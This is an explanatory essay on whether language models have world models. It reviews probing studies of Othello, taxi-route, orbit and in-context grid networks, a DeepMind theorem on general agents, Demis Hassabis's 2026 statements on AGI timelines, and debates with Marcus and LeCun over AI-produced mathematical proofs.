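Most of those who responded to Hassabis accepted his premise that language models have no usable model of the world and argued about what to build instead. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that this premise is too simple. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) that language models can work out the layout of a small invented world from text and represent it internally, but often use that representation poorly unless the prompt includes worked examples.

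In these experiments, "world model" mostly has a less demanding meaning than it does for DeepMind, LeCun or Marcus. By this definition, a network has a world model if researchers can read the state of its surroundings from its internal activity, and if changing that activity changes its output. A network can meet both conditions without being able to predict the results of an action, which is the ability Hassabis cares about most.

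### The Othello network

The classic experiment used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc turns over any line of opposing discs it traps. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4 or H6, and the network had to predict the next square, as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers gave the network no rules and no picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. They also trained a network without the games that began with one of the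 four possible opening moves, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues used a probe, a small separate classifier, to find out what the network was doing instead. They recorded the network's internal activity after a series of moves and trained the probe to predict from it whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The comparison matters because a powerful probe might compute the state of the board from traces of the moves, even if the network did not represent it.

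Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour, left the list of moves unchanged, and let the network finish its calculation. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions of legal moves contained an average of 0.12 errors across 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well in 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach.

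Marcus had argued that nobody can find where a language model keeps its record of a thing. In this network, researchers found the record and edited one entry, and the network's answers changed to match.

This record of the board was easy to miss, though, because simple linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its colour, and found a linear representation in the same network. A representation can look messy or absent when researchers look for it in the wrong terms. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that the models had learned the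 layout of the board as well as how to play.

Othello is a tiny, closed world, and the original network was trained on nothing else. The result shows that learning to predict the next item in a sequence can produce a world model, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has a model of, for example, a kitchen. There is some evidence from models trained on ordinary text. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites research in which these models represented geographical coordinates and a few basic physical concepts, but it calls such models "often reactive rather than truly predictive".

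### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model by itself. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the whole board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is hardly ever full.

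Their main experiment used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and turned each ride into a list of the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every turn. They trained one network on the shortest routes. For new pairs of places, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity 91 per cent of the time, which meant that the network had a map by the standards of the original Othello probe.

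The researchers then applied two tests that cover more than the next turn. The first compares taxis that have reached the same intersection by different streets and are going to the same destination. The same onward routes are open to both, so a network with a correct map should treat them alike. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1, which means its predictions depended heavily on how the taxi had got there. The second test compares taxis in different situations, where some onward routes are possible for one but not for the other. The network identified only about 20 per cent of those routes.

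A bad map matters once something goes wrong, even if it might not matter to a passenger who otherwise gets the shortest route. Vafa and colleagues therefore sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, to simulate detours such as those caused by closed roads. They always left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid, including those of a second network trained on random journeys through the city.

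| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random journeys | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route network was excellent only on the kind of route it had seen in training. The random-journey network did far better, and it passed the second test almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.50 on the first. The map the researchers drew from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional mistakes could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

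The variety of the training routes probably mattered more than their number. The random-journey network had trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route network, but a third network, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, did no better than the shortest-route network on the same-intersection test. The Othello results were similar. The network trained on random games passed the stricter tests, while another that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games did poorly, though it had also trained on far fewer games.

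Vafa and colleagues also tried the tests on chatbots, using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so this result is mainly useful for showing that a language model can give right answers without a consistent underlying world model.

### Orbits, Kepler and Newton

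*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) revised one of the main results on the sceptical side, about planets. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law can also be used to solve problems that don't involve ellipses.

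In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the Newtonian laws that explain them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were nearly perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet and examined its predictions for forces it had not seen.

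The reasoning behind this test is that a network should need only a few examples to predict the force if it already represents masses and distances, because those determine the force. A network that has only learned how orbits usually continue will have to guess it.

The force predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so the test was fair.

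The same paper suggests that networks may instead learn only as much as their task requires. When the researchers had Othello networks reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still had the same legal moves as the real board.

A smaller experiment tested the chatbots o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, and had to supply the remaining values without being told that they were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models had presumably read Newton's law many times, so their failure was in recognising where it applied. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and the companies have since replaced all three models.

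Liu and colleagues traced the original network's failure partly to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two, which made it hard for the network to learn distance, which gravity depends on. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added a little noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

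Their network still learned Kepler's description when it could see 100 earlier positions. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less precisely, at about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the force rose to about 0.999. A standard approximation for motion shows why two positions are enough:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

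r is the planet's position, a is its acceleration and Δt is the time between observations. The two known positions give the first two terms, but the last term has to be calculated from gravity. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network could not use Kepler's laws instead.

This weakens the claim that such networks learn only nonsense, since an ellipse is a good model of an orbit. But it doesn't show that Newton's law emerges naturally, because Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions already knowing the form of the law, and the longer memory gave better predictions. They also relied on probes, which show that the force is present in the network but not that the network would apply it to a new task.

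### Maps that models form but don't use

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks learned their worlds over long training runs. A chatbot also has to handle situations it first meets in a prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and listed the words in the order that a random walk would visit them. As the list grew, the models' internal representations of words on neighbouring squares became more alike, until the representations reflected the grid's layout.

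The researchers then gave the models pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two squares down", and asked for the partner of a new word. Open models from the Gemma and OLMo families scored about 40 per cent on a 4-by-4 grid and generally struggled on other layouts. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some of them scored above 75 per cent. This suggests they could often follow the rule, but not with the map they had formed themselves, a kind of representation Lepori and colleagues call "inert". The leading closed models, which write out their reasoning, sometimes succeeded but were not reliable either.

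Matsutani and colleagues repeated the task in September 2026 with one change. Before the question, they showed the model up to 32 solved examples from other grids, with the words in different places, so the model could not copy an answer. Accuracy improved on every grid they tried, and nine models from seven families benefited.

Probes of the Qwen3 models could read the grid equally well with and without the examples, so the examples had not improved the models' map of it. The researchers then erased the map from the models' activity and compared the damage with that from erasing something unrelated. Relative to that comparison, erasing the map did more damage when the examples were present. The models already had the information but barely used it until they were given examples. However, these models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, and a person with a new problem may have no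 solved examples to offer.

Language models have more trouble with larger simulated worlds. *World Agent* (2026) tested whether eight models could keep a world running by turning a story's events into changes in the world's state and carrying the consequences forward. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. This weakness is close to what Hassabis complained about in January. The benchmark measures behaviour, so it can't distinguish a model that has no representation of cause and effect from one that has a representation but fails to use it.

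### The theorem from Google DeepMind

Four researchers at Hassabis's company proved in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot be good at a wide range of long tasks unless it has learned a model of its environment.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with fixed probabilities. The agent can eventually reach any state from any other. It receives goals made up of at most n steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90 per cent as often.

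The researchers can extract the model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot pushes glasses off a table, and each has a 30 per cent chance of breaking. The robot can meet its goal either by breaking at most r of 100 glasses or by breaking more than r. Both involve the same pushing, so the robot has to commit to the more likely outcome. When r is small, it should bet on more than r breakages. As the researchers raise r, it should switch its bet at about 30, which reveals the probability of a glass breaking. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

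A less competent agent will switch in the wrong place, so the extracted probability P̂ may differ from the true probability P. The paper gives this bound on the error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a 30 per cent chance of breaking and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 22 percentage points if n is 11 and about 7 points if n is 101, so longer goals require a more accurate model. Even if an agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, its model's error can be at most about 9 points when n is 101. For very rare events, the error can still be large compared with the probability itself.

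Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The method can therefore work even when its assumptions don't strictly hold.

The theorem supports Hassabis's view that AGI needs a world model. It does not show that ChatGPT or Gemini has one, because nobody has shown that either meets its conditions. A chatbot observes only a small part of a changing world, and long-term planning is one of the abilities Hassabis says current systems lack. The theorem concerns what can be inferred from an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the agent uses the model to plan.

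*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, without mentioning its assumptions about the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, which is closer to real life. But the extended result is still about general agents, and Hassabis and his critics disagree partly over whether today's chatbots are general agents.

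The theorem also does not settle how to build a world model. Richens and colleagues think it strengthens the case for designing one explicitly, since a capable agent has to learn one anyway. Someone who favours scaling could reply that training a language model on enough long tasks would produce a world model without a separate design.

### "Lacks", "partial" or "unreliable"

"Language models lack world models" is too strong as a general statement. The Othello network represented its world and used that representation, and one such example is enough to refute the idea that next-word prediction can't produce a world model. The statement can still be true of a particular model and subject, such as the first orbit network and Newton's law.

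"Partial" accurately describes what the networks represent, which is often just enough for their training task. But it suggests that adding what is missing would always fix the problem, and the hidden grids show that a model can have the whole map and still give the wrong answer. "Unreliable" covers that failure too. It is also the safer word for the leading chatbots, because their makers rarely let outsiders examine their internal activity, and most independent tests can show only that a model failed, not why.

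The most defensible claim is therefore that language models have partial world models and use them unreliably. None of these experiments quite tests Hassabis's reported claim that current systems cannot run internal simulations to test a new hypothesis. A network that tracks an Othello board has a representation it could use in a simulation, but tracking a board is much simpler than simulating a world with different physics and detecting that the result makes no sense.

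## Whether events since January support the dead-end reading

Most of the networks in those experiments were small, and the chatbots were soon outdated. The leading systems of 2026 provide a rougher but more current test, because each of the three claims about language models suggests different developments during the year.

If language models are a dead end, their progress should have slowed or been limited to tasks close to their training data, while some other kind of system began to overtake them. If AGI needs language models and something else, they should have kept improving, but the same few gaps should have remained until somebody added a new mechanism. If scaling is enough, the gaps should have shrunk as the models grew, without a separate fix for each.

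These predictions are loose because the dead-end claim is about what a finished AGI system will contain, and nobody has built one. Language models could improve a great deal in a year and still turn out to be unnecessary for AGI. But the claim becomes less plausible if they keep gaining abilities that their critics thought they could not have.

### Hassabis from February to October

Hassabis's later remarks do not support the dead-end reading. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, he said of AGI, "I don't think we are there yet," and listed gaps in continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. In that account, he did not call any of these gaps fatal to the approach.

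In April the podcaster Harry Stebbings asked Hassabis about a world after language models. According to an unofficial transcript on Versolexis, Hassabis again put the chance that something was missing at 50/50 and suggested world models as one possibility. But he said the question was whether AGI needed anything else, "not that it's going to get replaced", and he expected whatever else it needed to be "built on top of these foundation models". He also spoke of an "LLM foundation model", which makes it hard to argue that he was defending foundation models while giving up on language models.

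Hassabis came closest to supporting the January headlines when he said that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would gain an advantage as "all the juice is being wrung out" of the last set of ideas. But in the same interview he called the returns from scaling "still very substantial", though a bit smaller than at the start.

Semafor reported that Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May by telling the audience, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." By "singularity" he meant the era that AGI would bring. He explained the line at Stanford that week, in a conversation McDowell (2026) published with a transcript. He said that agents and tools had become useful that year and that several things had come together sooner than he expected. He put AGI at around 2030, give or take a year.

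He also told the Stanford audience that the effectiveness of transformers for language was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in the world. One explanation he gave was that language is "more grounded than linguists probably thought". Another was that the people who rate a model's answers during training pass on a little of their own experience of the physical world with each yes or no. He offered no evidence for either idea, but both would help explain why models trained on text have partial world models.

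He was still interested in other kinds of world model. He told Semafor that an AGI would have to understand the physical world, and that planning in images instead of text was "almost certainly going to be needed".

On 26 May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported that Hassabis still expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. The article linked his forecast to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, but this is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence. Hassabis himself called the coming year of AI agents "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI, and language models are at the centre of those agents.

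In August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its leadership. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late at the time, and rivals had released powerful new models. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, wrote that Google needed to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about research directions such as world models. Shipper may be right about Hassabis's priorities, but he was an outsider, and Google did not attribute the change to delayed models. Preferring to research world models also doesn't imply that language models are a dead end.

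In January, Hassabis told CNBC that AGI was five to ten years away. By October, he expected it within two to three years, or roughly 2028 to 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in a Wall Street Journal profile, summarised in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. The shift may be smaller than it looks, because he also gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 in January, and he answered "Not really" when Stebbings asked in April whether his timeline had changed.

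Coverage of the profile doesn't explain what changed his mind. Still, someone who thought the industry's main technology was a dead end would be unlikely to bring the AGI date forward unless a replacement was advancing very quickly. He had not lowered his standard for AGI either. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reports that he still thought AGI would have to think consistently and produce original ideas, unlike current models.

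### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The most striking progress of 2026 was in mathematics. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May, AI disproved a conjecture by Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June, the best model solved only six or seven of ten research-level problems in a new test. In September, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases.

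OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, published hundreds of manuscripts with results on 372 of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. By 10 October, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level.

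Hassabis argued in January that current systems mostly recombine patterns and so struggle to produce anything really new. Some mathematicians saw new ideas in the October proofs. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers" and thought mathematicians who understood those ideas could use them to do all sorts of new things.

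Roman Sauer gave a more specific example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his replaces a manifold (a curved space of any number of dimensions) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that relied on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

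The trick was already in print, so one could call that recombination. But Sauer began by noting that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If reusing a known idea in an unexpected place counts as invention when a person does it, it is hard to dismiss when a model does. So "mostly recombines patterns" may describe these systems accurately without implying that they are very limited.

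The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

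De Toffoli and Duede think that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't. This is a serious objection to the proofs as mathematics, but it has little to do with what AGI will be made of. The Riemann proof was also longer than it had to be. Alpöge put its length at about 60,000 pages. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

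These results are much better evidence against a general slowdown than against LeCun, who had made an exception for mathematics before any of the autumn proofs appeared. He told Gamble, whose firm invests in his company, that language models work well in coding and mathematics because manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning" there. Asked whether they would reach human-level intelligence, he said, "Absolutely no." He deserves some credit for naming in advance the two fields where the models went on to do best. But the exception is quite large, and it fits poorly with his argument at Davos that the models succeed because language is easy.

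### Whether these systems are still language models

The best defense of the dead-end reading is that the successes of 2026 may have come from the reinforcement learning, tools, search and proof checkers that developers had added to language models, rather than from the models themselves.

Marcus had been making this argument since the spring. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave that title to Claude Code and insisted that it "is NOT a pure LLM". Leaked source code had shown that its central 3,167-line file contained a large set of if–then rules, with 486 branch points, of a kind the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised. In a May post on X, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code and called the product "categorically *not* a victory for pure LLMs". Later that month, Marcus (2026) described the laboratories' use of such tools as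 "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

Marcus (2026) made a similar point about mathematics in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the day after OpenAI's October release. He complained that the company had disclosed neither the model's architecture nor its procedure, and wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality. The complaint about disclosure was fair, because Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had released the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

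In Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, he called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge had guided Claude over a period of months, and both had relied on Lean and on mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds of people or more. Medicine and business have no equivalent. Marcus compared the result to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was amazing but didn't generalise to much else. (He also repeated the 250,000-page figure, a day before Alpöge admitted that it was a joke.)

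Part of this reply depends on what counts as a language model. Reinforcement learning changes the numbers inside the network, and developers have used it for years to turn text predictors into chatbots, including ChatGPT. If reinforcement learning disqualifies a system, then ChatGPT was never a language model, and the headline that called it a dead end was not about language models. A proof checker, by contrast, is a separate program that works equally well on proofs written by humans.

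How much of the credit should the checker get? Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of producing a valid proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one valid proof in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

which for p = 0.01 and k = 500 is more than 99 per cent. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the few valid proofs among hundreds of bad ones. With a checker, a model that is usually wrong becomes very useful. But if p is zero, the formula gives zero however many attempts the system makes. Lean can reject a bad idea, but someone or something else has to have the good one.

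The checker matters, and Marcus is right that most fields don't have one, but that doesn't show that the language model's work was unimportant. The October results also don't look like brute force. Leech and colleagues estimated that each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem, so the human guidance that Marcus stressed in the Riemann case was largely absent.

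Another problem with the comparison to Deep Blue is that Deep Blue could only play chess. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that as a student he had been more impressed by Kasparov, who could also speak five languages and drive a car. Claude is more like Kasparov in this respect, at least for work on a computer. Marcus's argument would be stronger if the Riemann proof had come from a program built only for number theory.

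Language models have also removed one of the main obstacles to symbolic AI. Cyc's staff had to write its facts in formal logic by hand. By November 2026, AI systems were turning written proofs into checkable code well enough to change mathematics, according to a headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In such a system, the neural network writes the formal input that people used to write for the symbolic part.

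A cleaner test would run the same model with and without its tools, and an older model with the newer tools. If most of the improvement came from the tools, Marcus would have a strong case. OpenAI disclosed too little about its October procedure for outsiders to make that comparison.

A reader commenting on Marcus's April post pointed out that generative AI has had symbolic parts almost from the start, such as the simple text matching OpenAI used to screen GPT-3's output. The reader meant this to support Marcus, but it also weakens the argument. If a word filter makes a system neurosymbolic, almost every commercial chatbot has been a hybrid, and none of their successes could count in favour of language models.

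Marcus's reply is a good argument against Brockman's view that text models will reach AGI, since it suggests that language models needed help even with the tasks they do best. It does not support the dead-end claim, because the hybrid he praises most has a language model at its centre. Marcus wrote in April that the neurosymbolic part of his 2020 programme had "already come to pass", and that knowledge, reasoning and world models were still to come.

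### What was still missing

LeCun responded to the autumn's results by pointing to what AI still couldn't do. After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, declared that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun answered that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence, according to Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (2026). At a summer conference, he had called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

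This is a fair answer to Wang. Robotics was still weak, and proofs and programs are unusual because a computer can check them in seconds. But a missing ability does not by itself distinguish a dead end from an incomplete system. If somebody builds a household robot in which a language model plans and a JEPA predicts what will happen to the glasses, language models will not have been a dead end, even though LeCun will have been right about robots.

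LeCun has also offered more direct evidence. Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that on 29 October he and Randall Balestriero posted a study arguing that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it counts against the idea that sheer size produces a good world model. It would not show that the small model can replace the large one, because a system also has to use its picture of the world, and Lepori's hidden grids showed that models can have a map and fail to use it.

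Continual learning is a better test of the three claims because how it is solved will matter. In April, Hassabis told Stebbings that all the leading laboratories were working on it, but none had found a way to add new knowledge to a model that had taken months to train. He suggested that the brain does this partly during sleep, when it replays the day's memories and merges some of them with existing knowledge. He called long context windows "a bit brute force" by comparison.

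If larger models with longer context windows needed nothing else, scaling would look sufficient. If a laboratory had to add a process like sleep to an existing language model, that would show that language models were not enough alone. The dead-end claim would gain real support only if another kind of system learned continually and then outperformed language models at the tasks they are used for. LeCun's company, which set aside its first year for research, had not yet produced a system that could be tested against them.

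The ability to produce new theories is the hardest gap to judge. The Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 4,000 problems were questions people had already asked, but Hassabis wants a system that can come up with new questions. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

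The test would be difficult to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern language model, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little text to learn from. A success would also be hard to interpret, because Einstein published one of the theory's central ideas, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907, and the system would start with that hint. Even a clear pass would settle the argument about language models only if researchers then removed the language model and tested whether the system could still pass.
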